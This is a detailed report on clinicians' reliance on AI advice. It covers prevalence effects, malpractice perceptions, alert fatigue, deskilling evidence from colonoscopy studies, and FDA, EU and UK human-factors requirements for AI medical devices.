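| Patients are real and can sue | Overruling the AI looks bad if the patient comes to harm | Doctors return to the practice they know |
| Nobody is watching | Doctors check advice less carefully | Doctors feel less obliged to use the tool |
| Time is short | Accepting advice is quicker than overruling it | Doctors skip advice that comes late or takes effort to open |
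| Use continues for months | Trust grows, and unaided skill may fade | Visible errors and false alarms wear trust down |

### How common the disease is

Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 90% of patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The table shows its results for 1,000 patients.

| | Half have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
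| True alarms | 450 | 9 |
| False alarms | 50 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 8% |
| Share of all-clears that are right | 90% | 99.9% |

The detector classifies 90% of patients correctly in both columns, so its overall accuracy doesn't show the change. Experiments often resemble the first column. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a standard laboratory search task has a target on half the trials, whereas breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. At the screening rate, only about 3% of this detector's alarms would be correct.

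A difference in the share of patients who are ill can change the follow rate even when doctors respond to each kind of advice in the same way. If doctors accept 80% of true alarms and 30% of false ones in both settings, they follow 75% of alarms when half the patients are ill and 34% when 1% are. If they also agree with every all-clear, the follow rate across all recommendations rises from 87.5% when half the patients are ill to 92.9% when 1% are.

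Doctors probably don't respond the same way in a study and in the clinic, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, using 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Over nine months, they added the images to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. With these images included, about 1% of cases had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

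Radiologists who expect few cancers are less likely to call an image abnormal, so they would presumably also reject more of an AI's alarms, including true ones. The claim about AI alarms is an inference, because Evans and colleagues measured missed cancers, not reliance on AI.

Doctors may also fail to discount alarms enough when disease is rare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which physicians mistook a test's sensitivity for the chance that a positive result was right. If a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity came back positive, they would put the chance of cancer at 80%, when it is about 7% at a prevalence of 1%. Such a doctor would follow far too many alarms in a screening clinic, yet would look well calibrated in an experiment where half the patients were ill.

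### Real patients and lawsuits

Clinicians can't be sued for decisions they make about hypothetical patients in a study. Legal scholars have worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested potential jurors' views with 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 for *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). They added German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

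Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI and then chose a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, which harmed her. They rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
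|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laypeople | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The article prints the third figure for German physicians as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

US laypeople rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed with her, whichever dose she gave. Among German physicians, the AI's agreement mattered most when she gave the nonstandard dose, while among German laypeople it made a clear difference only when she gave the standard dose. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, all three groups judged it about equally reasonable to accept or reject the advice.

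Studies of missed diagnoses support the same conclusion. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that, in earlier work by the same team, mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable for agreeing with the AI than for disagreeing with it. Jurors judged the radiologist less harshly when they were told the AI's error rate. Disclosing that rate could matter a great deal in screening, where a doctor who dismisses an alarm is usually right.

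Doctors therefore have some legal reason to follow AI more often at work than in an experiment. On 9 November 2026, the American Medical Association adopted a policy to seek laws protecting physicians who decline an AI recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

But the experiments measured what jurors and experts think of a doctor, not what doctors do. A doctor who believes the older legal warnings might avoid following unusual AI advice even though jurors would not hold it against her. The differences are also modest, with every average above the middle of the scale. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded almost half of their US participants, mainly for failing attention checks or not finishing. There is good evidence that overruling an AI can look worse in court, but little evidence of how much this changes treatment.

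### Knowing that someone is watching

People who know researchers are studying them may check advice more carefully than usual, which would make overreliance look rarer than it is. They may also use a tool more because they think the researchers want them to.

The mammogram experiment gives a little evidence on this, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. In the clinic they had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, since radiologists should try harder for patients they believe are real.

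Radiologists could find more cancers by examining images more carefully or simply by being readier to call them abnormal, but greater readiness alone would also produce many more false alarms. False alarms rose from 20% of normal images in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory. Under the standard statistical model of such judgements, greater readiness alone would have raised them to about 42% for the same gain in cancers found. The radiologists therefore seem to have also judged the images somewhat better in the laboratory, perhaps because they knew that their answers counted or because nobody interrupted them. With only 50 normal images, though, this apparent improvement in judgement could easily be due to chance.

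Of the proposed causes, being observed has the least evidence. Gur and colleagues' radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory, so being in a study doesn't reliably improve performance. Being observed in the clinic can also increase reliance on AI, and may have done so at Penda once managers began comparing clinicians with their peers.

### Time, interruptions and repeated alerts

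Overruling an AI takes time. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* cites a study by Mehrizi and colleagues in which radiologists averaged 79 seconds per task overall, but 89 seconds when the AI was wrong and they still reached the right answer. Ten seconds matters little for one image. For the 99 false alarms in the screening example, it adds up to more than a quarter of an hour, and a radiologist who is behind schedule could save it by accepting the AI's answer. (The AI may also have been wrong on harder images, which would have taken longer anyway.)

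Interruptions probably push the same way, if Parasuraman and Manzey's attention-based account of complacency holds for doctors.

Time pressure lowers reliance when the advice is easy to miss. In a vignette study, every participant sees the advice before the final decision, but some of Penda's early feedback arrived after the clinician had moved on, and physicians at Cedars-Sinai had to scroll down to find theirs. Advice that arrives after the prescription can change it only if the doctor reopens the case. Even a small effort to see the advice may put people off. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), when participants could choose whether to see the computer's marks on a mammogram, few used them. Participants who had to search the image before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers than those who saw the marks at once, and they had no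 more false alarms.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts after seeing too many of them, especially false ones. It could easily develop in screening. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026), three AI products made between 65 and 147 false detections per 1,000 examinations, while the doctors who had first read the images made two.

Doctors have little chance to tire of alerts in a short experiment. In the example with 1% prevalence, a doctor's first ten alerts have a 42% chance of all being false. When half the patients are ill, ten false alerts in a row are practically impossible.

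Too many alarms may have weakened reliance on AI even within a reader study. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (2026) compared two versions of chest X-ray software, one tuned to catch more abnormalities and one tuned to raise fewer false alarms. Expert readers found significantly more abnormalities only with the second. The researchers suggest that experts relied less on the first version because it raised so many alarms. This is a guess, and experts also wrongly flagged more normal images when they had software support, which would be odd if they were ignoring it.

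Ignoring alerts isn't always under-reliance. In the screening example, 99 of the 108 alarms are false, so a doctor who dismisses all of them is usually right, but she also misses the nine true ones.

### Change with repeated use

Few trials are designed to show how reliance develops. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm. They propose splitting its effect into two parts:

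Effect after a period of use = effect on first use + effect of habituation

The first-use effect is the difference in decisions between clinicians seeing the advice for the first time and clinicians who have never had it. Habituation is the further change that comes with continued access to the advice. A vignette study with a dozen cases mostly measures the first-use effect. If a tool improves decisions by 8 points on first use and habituation then worsens them by 10, the trial will show a benefit, but decisions in routine care will be 2 points worse than without the tool.

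Habituation can also help explain the difference. Wang and Baiocchi model three patterns: growing automation bias, growing alert fatigue, and calibration, in which people learn when to trust the algorithm. They also cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of its later advice. Two hospitals with the same tool could therefore develop different habits if clinicians at only one of them saw it make errors in the first week.

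People can calibrate their reliance on AI only if they find out when it was wrong. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 members of the public to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with AI advice. Reliance became more appropriate over time when the AI's training data were balanced, but not when the data contained too many dengue cases. Clinicians may learn more slowly than people in such experiments, because a patient who gets better might have recovered on any dose, and one who gets worse may go to another hospital. Even prompt feedback does not guarantee calibration. In Vinas and colleagues' experiments, physicians treating a fictitious disease saw 60 outcomes and still believed in a meaningless AI label.

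### Loss of unaided skill

Clinicians may also get worse at working without the AI, which researchers call deskilling. They would then make more errors for the AI to correct, and would less often have a right answer to defend when the AI is wrong. No short trial can detect this change in reliance. In a survey of US health workers reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

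The main evidence is about detection during colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to find polyps. From then on, the centres used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

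The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from that of anything else that changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of procedures nearly doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have been more rushed. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had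 started highest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean.

Another reason for doubt is that endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients on days when they had the AI, down from 28.4% before they started using it. If the patients were similar and the AI helped as much as it did in randomised trials, the rate should have risen above 28.4%. Either the endoscopists had become less attentive even with the AI on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

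If the AI did cause the fall, reduced attention seems a more likely explanation than lost skill. Endoscopists who are used to a box appearing around each polyp might search less actively on days without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that endoscopists this experienced were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months. They make this argument to rule out other trends over time, but it counts equally against deskilling.

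A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted patients with a polyp at least 5 mm across, so the percentages below are comparable only within a row.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
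|---|---|---|---|
| Polish endoscopists, all experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian endoscopists, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian endoscopists, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The apparent gain among inexperienced endoscopists disappeared once the researchers accounted for which endoscopist had done each colonoscopy.

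The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a lapse in attention could therefore have occurred in Poland and worn off in Norway. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change, so any loss may have been mostly in small growths, and the Norwegian study didn't count the smallest polyps. The Norwegian results for experienced endoscopists are also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

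Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI stayed steady after AI was introduced. However, gains in experience over that time could have hidden some loss of skill. Overall, the evidence for lasting deskilling is weak, but it remains plausible that clinicians' attention drops temporarily while they regularly use AI.

Even a temporary drop in doctors' unaided detection would distort trial results. In Poland, after the AI was introduced, detection was 22.4% without it and 25.3% with it, an apparent gain of 2.9 points. Detection with the AI was 3.1 points lower than in the months before it arrived, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A trial that switches the AI on and off for the same doctors would show only the gain. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the benefit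 in earlier randomised trials.

### Why one correction factor would not work

The examples so far give very different factors by which a hospital would multiply a trial's follow rate to predict its own. In the screening example, the follow rate for alarms falls from 75% to 34%, a factor of 0.46. In Toronto, the factor is 0.73 for the first real patients (61% instead of 83%), but 0.96 using the later informal count of 80%. At the hospital in Groningen, where clinicians accepted 23 of 25 proton therapy plans in tests and all 78 in routine use, it is 1.09.

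An average of these factors would suit none of the tools. The right factor for each tool depends on how rare the disease is, whether the advice arrives in time, how many false alarms doctors have already seen, and who else is checking the work. It can also change while the software stays the same. Doctors may distrust a tool in its first month and fully trust it by the twelfth, or check a screening alarm carefully at first and later click through it by reflex.

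## What human-factors evidence do US regulators ask for before approval?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and some clinical software legally counts as a device. The maker of such software may have to show that clinicians can use it without making dangerous mistakes. This human-factors evidence comes mostly from simulated use and is meant to find design flaws, not to predict how often clinicians will follow the software's advice.

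Only statutes and regulations bind companies, and most of the detail about testing with users is in FDA guidance. In guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and a company can take another approach if it still satisfies the law. However, a company that ignores the guidance risks a slower review.

### Which software is exempt

In 2016 Congress removed some decision support from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exemption. The consultancy Innolitics transcribes the full text in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Software is exempt only if it meets all four statutory criteria:

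1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the intention is not for her to rely primarily on them.

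The first criterion rules out an exemption for AI that reads X-rays, mammograms, electrocardiograms or colonoscopy video. Software that plans radiotherapy from a patient's scans is also a device. Software for drug treatment is less clear-cut, because much of the information it uses is text and single test results. One laboratory blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. An insulin tool that analyses the stream is therefore a device, while one that uses occasional blood tests might be exempt if it meets the other criteria.

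For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that makers describe the software's inputs, how they developed and validated the algorithm, and any missing patient data. In one of the agency's examples, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies counts as a device if it neither provides the full study reports nor identifies the studies that best match the patient. A similar tool for chemotherapy can be exempt because it does both.

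This criterion concerns whether clinicians can check the advice, not whether they do so or whether checking helps. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians could read the passages that the LLM cited, yet they often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the LLM's wrong one. A tool could meet the fourth criterion and still lead clinicians to give up right answers in this way. FDA's guidance says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" to see whether a tool meets the criterion, and it sets no limit on how often users may follow wrong advice.

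The 2026 guidance also made the disclosures easier to provide. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) argues that the 2022 version seemed to demand an almost impossible amount of detail. The 2026 version accepts a general summary of the software's approach and warns against overloading the reader. Clinicians on a busy ward are more likely to read a short summary, but it may leave out what they would need to spot a mistake.

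### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The biggest change concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. Under the 2022 version, such software was a device. Under the new version, a specific treatment output still fails the third criterion, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria.

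The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), describes such software as non-device. Gonzalez and Newberger explain more precisely that FDA has chosen not to regulate these tools but remains free to do so later. Under either description, the maker currently needs no FDA review and submits no human-factors evidence.

Small changes to a tool can bring it back under review, as these examples from the guidance show:

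| Tool that FDA does not intend to regulate | Version that FDA would regulate |
|---|---|
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

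The condition that only one option is appropriate will be hard to apply to many treatments, because two insulin doses, for example, may both be reasonable. It is also doubtful that a list protects clinicians better than a single answer does. In Spitzer and colleagues' diagnostic experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice more often when it topped a list of five than when it appeared alone, although there were few such cases.

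FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A sepsis alert is therefore a device even if it uses only the patient's record. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the boundary is unclear. A prediction about the next 24 hours is too urgent, but the guidance doesn't specify how far ahead a prediction must be to avoid FDA review.

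The agency justifies this partly by automation bias, which, according to its guidance, increases when action is urgent. Cooley objects that FDA supports its concern with a single aeronautics article from 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair, but newer medical experiments support the concern. In Jabbour and colleagues' treatment study, wrong AI predictions made clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI. The effect of urgency is less certain, because time pressure can also lower reliance.

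### How human-factors validation works

Software regulated as a medical device may need human-factors validation, a test of the finished product with representative users. The main source is FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which the agency revised in August 2026 under the same title. According to the consultancy Research Collective, FDA's revision history lists updated definitions, a shorter section on documentation, and the removal of an appendix with a sample report. The new definitions are closer to the international usability standard. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) concludes that expectations for validation testing have not fundamentally changed. None of the listed changes concerns the number of participants, so the 2016 method still applies.

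The maker starts with a use-related risk analysis, a table that lists each task a user does with the device, what could go wrong, how badly it could hurt someone, and how the design reduces the risk. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm. FDA judges this by the severity of the harm alone, because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate in advance.

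For an invented insulin-dosing tool, part of the table might look like this:

| Task | Possible use error | Possible harm | Risk control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the patient's weight | Doctor enters 154 (pounds) in a field for kilograms | Dose more than doubles | Show the unit clearly and query unlikely weights |
| Read the recommended dose | Doctor reads yesterday's dose as today's | Wrong dose | Show the date beside the dose |
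| Decide whether to accept the dose | Doctor accepts a dose based on an outdated glucose reading | Dangerously low blood sugar | Warn when the reading is old |

All three tasks are critical. The first two involve ordinary screen-design problems, and FDA's hypothetical examples include users who enter pounds instead of kilograms. The third may involve overreliance, but this is tested only if the maker thinks to list the decision as a task and include an outdated reading in the test.

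The maker then tries to remove the hazards. FDA prefers design changes, then protective features such as alerts, and, as a last resort, warnings in the manual and training. If users still make serious errors in the validation test, the maker can't rely on better instructions or more training without new data showing that they work. So if doctors accepted dangerous doses in the test, adding a line to the manual telling them to use their own judgement would not be enough.

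Participants in the validation test should represent the real users and perform every critical task, using the final version of the interface in conditions realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use. Depending on the device, that could mean dim lighting, several alarms, distractions or other work to do at the same time. Participants get the same training as real users, then wait an hour or even days before the test so that they have time to forget some of it. Unlike the sepsis clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study, they can't think aloud as they work, because FDA considers that this doesn't reflect real use.

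These requirements make validation more realistic in some ways than many experiments on AI advice. A vignette study that presents one case at a time, without interruptions, would be a poor validation test for a tool that doctors will use on a noisy ward.

### Why 15 people per group?

FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks or if their knowledge or abilities would probably change how they use the device. If endocrinologists, junior ward doctors and nurses would all use the insulin tool differently, the maker would need at least 45 people. Except in unusual cases, participants should live in the US and not work for the maker.

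The number comes from a 2003 study by Faulkner, who tested software on 60 people and looked at how many of its known problems smaller groups would have found. Groups of five found 86% on average, but one found only 55%. Groups of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. Groups of 30 averaged only about two percentage points more. FDA acknowledges that nobody can calculate a statistically correct sample size for a particular device, because people differ in how likely they are to run into a problem.

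Fifteen participants may be enough to discover that a problem exists, but they are far too few to measure how common it is. If one doctor in ten would accept a certain dangerous dose, there is a 21% chance that all 15 participants would reject it. That result would be statistically compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 18%.

FDA describes human-factors validation as mainly qualitative and sets no numerical pass mark for use errors. Observers record each error and each close call, where the user makes a mistake but recovers in time, and then interview the participant to find the cause. In one hypothetical example, three participants start flushing an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. They say the options on the screen confused them, and two others who made no error say the same. The maker redesigns the screen, tests it again and finds no more errors.

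Sometimes the test itself causes the error. In another of FDA's hypothetical examples, a user doesn't check a component's expiry date because he doesn't expect anything in a test to have expired. The maker can call this a test artefact and leave the design alone. But FDA warns that many such explanations may mean that the test was too unlike real use and needs repeating. This warning is useful for predicting everyday behaviour, but it covers only errors that the test causes. An interview can reveal those, but it is less likely to reveal that someone avoided an error because observers were present.

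The 2016 guidance defines use error in a way that may not cover following wrong advice. The user must do something the maker did not expect, the result must differ from what the user expected, and device failure must not be the only cause. Accepting a bad dose could be a use error if the maker expects doctors to check each dose and reject bad ones, but it looks like correct use of a device that gave a wrong answer if the maker expects them to accept the recommendation. Whether overreliance appears in the results may therefore depend on how the maker describes normal use.

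FDA's examples include one case of lost trust, in which a user ignores a genuine overheating warning because the device has given so many false alarms. One suggested remedy is to reduce the false alarms. The method can therefore address how people respond to software's output as well as how they use buttons and labels. However, a single test session can't reproduce months of false alarms.

When simulation is inadequate, FDA recommends testing the device in actual use after simulated tests have shown that it is reasonably safe. Manufacturers can also collect human-factors data during a clinical study. The agency cautions that people in these studies usually have different training and closer supervision than ordinary users, and that their behaviour should be interpreted accordingly.

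### What the maker has to submit

Device makers do not always have to send FDA their human-factors test results. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) recommends how much to submit. It was issued on 29 May and has applied since 1 August. It covers several routes to market, including premarket approval and the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

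FDA staff explained the guidance to manufacturers in a July town hall, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). The maker answers up to four questions, called Decision Points:

- **A: Is this a change to an existing device?** If so, go to B. If not, go to C. A new device can count as a change if its interface is similar to that of another device the company sells and the company relies on the earlier evidence.
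- **B: Does the change affect the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling?** If not, the submission is in Category 1. If so, go to C.
- **C: Does a new device have critical tasks, or does the change add or affect any?** If not, the submission is in Category 2. If so, go to D.
- **D: Should the maker submit validation data?** This depends on how complex the interface is, whether similar ones have a safe history, and whether existing risk controls are adequate. If the answer is no, the submission is in Category 2. If yes, it is in Category 3.

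| Category | Human-factors information to submit | FDA's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conclusion and a brief summary | Lesion-detection software with a better algorithm and the same interface |
| 2 | Also a description of the users, setting, training and interface, known use problems, and reasons for not submitting test data | An infusion pump with a larger reservoir, or a new single-use blood lancet |
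| 3 | Also the risk analysis and the results of validation testing | An infusion pump that replaces its monochrome screen with a touchscreen |

Decision Point D is new. Under the 2022 draft, any new or affected critical task led to Category 3, according to Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*. Now, for example, FDA doesn't ask for test data for a new blood lancet, even though it has critical tasks, because it is simple and similar to lancets already on sale. Lenz warns that makers should still be ready to share results they leave out, because reviewers often ask for them.

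It is hard to predict where a new AI treatment tool would fall. Deciding whether to accept a drug dose could easily be a critical task, but the interface might be a single number on a screen, simpler than an infusion pump's menus. A maker could argue that such a screen needs no new test data, even though judging whether the number is right may be very difficult. At the town hall, FDA's Anthony Maiorana declined to give a fixed definition of a complex interface, saying that complexity depends on the context and that AI keeps changing what counts as complex. Under the guidance, FDA could therefore ask for data, and a maker could argue against it.

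The category affects only the paperwork. FDA's Andrea Fiala confirmed that a Category 1 device must meet the same standard of validation testing as a similar Category 3 device. The binding rule, the Quality Management System Regulation, requires makers of the devices it covers to include usability in their design requirements, validate the design and keep records. Companies use their own procedures to decide when a human-factors validation test is necessary, since the regulation does not require every maker to run one.

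| Subject | Binding law | FDA's recommendation or policy |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt software | The four statutory criteria | How to interpret them, and not enforcing the rules for some single recommendations |
| Testing with users | Usability requirements and design validation, where the quality regulation applies | Realistic simulation with at least 15 people per group |
| Submission to FDA | The legal requirements of each route to market | Decision Points A to D and the three categories |

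### A better algorithm behind the same screen

The Category 1 example matters most for AI. In it, a company that already sells software for detecting lesions in the digestive tract improves the algorithm without changing the interface. In FDA's sample text, the company states that the users, uses, settings, labelling and training are the same, that no further risk controls are necessary, and that it is therefore submitting no new human-factors test data. FDA still reviews the new algorithm, because that change is the reason for the submission.

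This makes sense if the concern is whether users can operate the software, because a doctor who could see and understand the old version's marks can do the same with the new version's. But she may rely on the marks differently even though the screen has not changed. If the software misses fewer lesions, she may search less carefully for those it still misses. If it finds more lesions by raising more alarms, she may start to dismiss the alarms.

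Suppose the original software matches the detector in the earlier screening example, which raises nine true alarms and 99 false ones among 1,000 patients, 1% of whom have a lesion. An update catches 95% of lesions instead of 90%, but clears only 85% of healthy patients instead of 90%. It raises about 9.5 true alarms and 149 false ones, so the share of alarms that are correct falls from 8% to 6%. For every 1,000 patients, the update adds about 50 alarms and detects an average of 0.5 more lesions.

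Whether that is a good trade depends on how she responds, and FDA's example does not require the maker to test her response again. Repeating a 15-person simulation would probably reveal little about a change of this kind, as a maker could reasonably argue, but that is a reason to use a different test rather than to assume that behaviour stays the same.

### Reader studies and wrong advice

Makers of AI that analyses medical images often also use reader studies, which test accuracy with the AI, not whether people can operate it safely. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers performance validation and usability evaluation in separate appendices. FDA issued it in January 2025 as a draft for comment, and even a final version would contain only recommendations.

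| | Human-factors validation | Reader study |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can users avoid serious use errors? | Does accuracy improve with AI? |
| Typical result | A list of errors and their causes | Accuracy with and without AI |
| Participants do | Every critical task, in realistic conditions | Many stored cases |
| Would show the following of wrong advice if | The maker plants wrong advice and treats accepting it as an error | Researchers report results separately for cases where the AI was wrong |

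Neither test necessarily measures how often clinicians follow wrong advice. The reader study comes closer, because its cases have known answers and its AI makes some mistakes. If the same readers judge each image with and without AI, researchers can estimate relative self-reliance (RSR). But the main result is usually overall accuracy, which can hide RSR.

In this invented example, two groups of readers each judge 200 images. The readers are 80% accurate alone, their AI is 90% accurate, and their errors are independent of the AI's.

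| | Cautious readers | Deferential readers |
|---|---|---|
| Own errors that the AI could correct | 36 | 36 |
| Errors corrected | 18 (RAIR 50%) | 27 (RAIR 75%) |
| Right answers that the AI contradicts | 16 | 16 |
| Right answers kept | 16 (RSR 100%) | 7 (RSR 44%) |
| Accuracy with AI | 89% | 89% |

Both studies would report a gain of nine percentage points. The cautious readers never follow wrong advice when they were right alone, while the deferential readers do so in nine of 16 such cases. Suppose the AI's accuracy then falls to 70% at a hospital with different patients, and both groups keep responding the same way. The cautious readers would be 87% accurate, while the deferential readers would be only 77% accurate, less than when working alone.

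The small number of AI errors also limits what a reader study can show. If the AI is 90% accurate, it gives wrong advice on only 20 of the 200 images, and readers working alone get about 16 of those right. Researchers could add more errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms, but the AI's accuracy in the study would no longer match that of the product the company wants to sell. A company trying to show how well its AI works may therefore need a different set of cases from a hospital worried about overreliance.

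## What do European and British rules require?

European law requires makers of medical devices to reduce the risk of use error. From August 2028, makers of most AI devices will also have to help users guard against automation bias. Neither duty clearly requires makers to measure how often clinicians follow wrong AI advice. British device law derives from older EU rules and contains no specific duty on automation bias, though the regulator plans new guidance on human factors.

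### The Medical Device Regulation

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers some decision-support software that US regulators do not regulate. Software that informs treatment decisions generally falls into Class IIa or higher, so a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to assess devices, must check it before sale. The FDA does not intend to regulate certain tools that recommend a single antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and history, but in the EU such a tool would probably need a notified body's certificate.

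To limit use error, the Regulation requires the maker to reduce, as far as possible, the risks from the device's ergonomic features and from the environment in which people will use it. The maker must also consider users' technical knowledge, experience, education and training and, where relevant, their medical and physical condition. An insulin tool therefore has to suit a junior doctor on a night shift as well as the endocrinologists who helped to develop it. The Regulation sets no test method, number of participants or pass mark for this.

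The maker must also carry out a clinical evaluation, which assesses data on whether the device is safe and brings the promised benefit when people use it as intended. The data can come from the maker's own trials, published studies or, under certain conditions, studies of an equivalent device. But if the intended use is for a doctor to check every dose, good results from a trial with careful doctors could support the evaluation without showing what happens once doctors stop checking.

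Post-market clinical follow-up could fill that gap. After a device goes on sale, its maker normally has to keep collecting clinical data, watch for new risks and look for systematic misuse. The maker of an insulin tool could log each recommended dose with the dose the doctor prescribed, then ask experts to judge the cases where the advice looked wrong. The Regulation permits such a study but does not specifically require it.

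Incident reports are a poor substitute. The Regulation counts use error due to ergonomic features as a possible incident, but doctors won't report an error if they never notice that the advice was wrong.

### The usability standard, IEC 62366-1

Makers commonly address use error by following IEC 62366-1, an international standard for designing and testing devices so that people can use them safely. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explains the process in the MHRA's *Guidance on applying human factors and usability engineering to medical devices* (2021). The maker describes the users, their training and the places where they will work, reviews known problems with similar devices, and lists the errors that users could make. It then tests the design in two ways:

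| | Formative evaluation | Summative evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| When | Repeatedly during design | Near the end, on the finished product or an equivalent |
| Purpose | Find problems and improve the design | Show that intended users can avoid serious use errors |
| Typical methods | Expert review, or users thinking aloud as they try a prototype | Realistic tasks without prompts, usually in simulation |
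| What follows | A better design | A judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

During formative evaluation, six doctors might try a prototype of an insulin tool, and two might accept a dose without noticing that the glucose reading behind it is a day old. The maker could then move the reading's date beside the dose and test again. In the summative evaluation, new participants would use the final screen, and any doctor who accepted a dose based on an outdated reading would count against the design if the maker had listed that as a use error.

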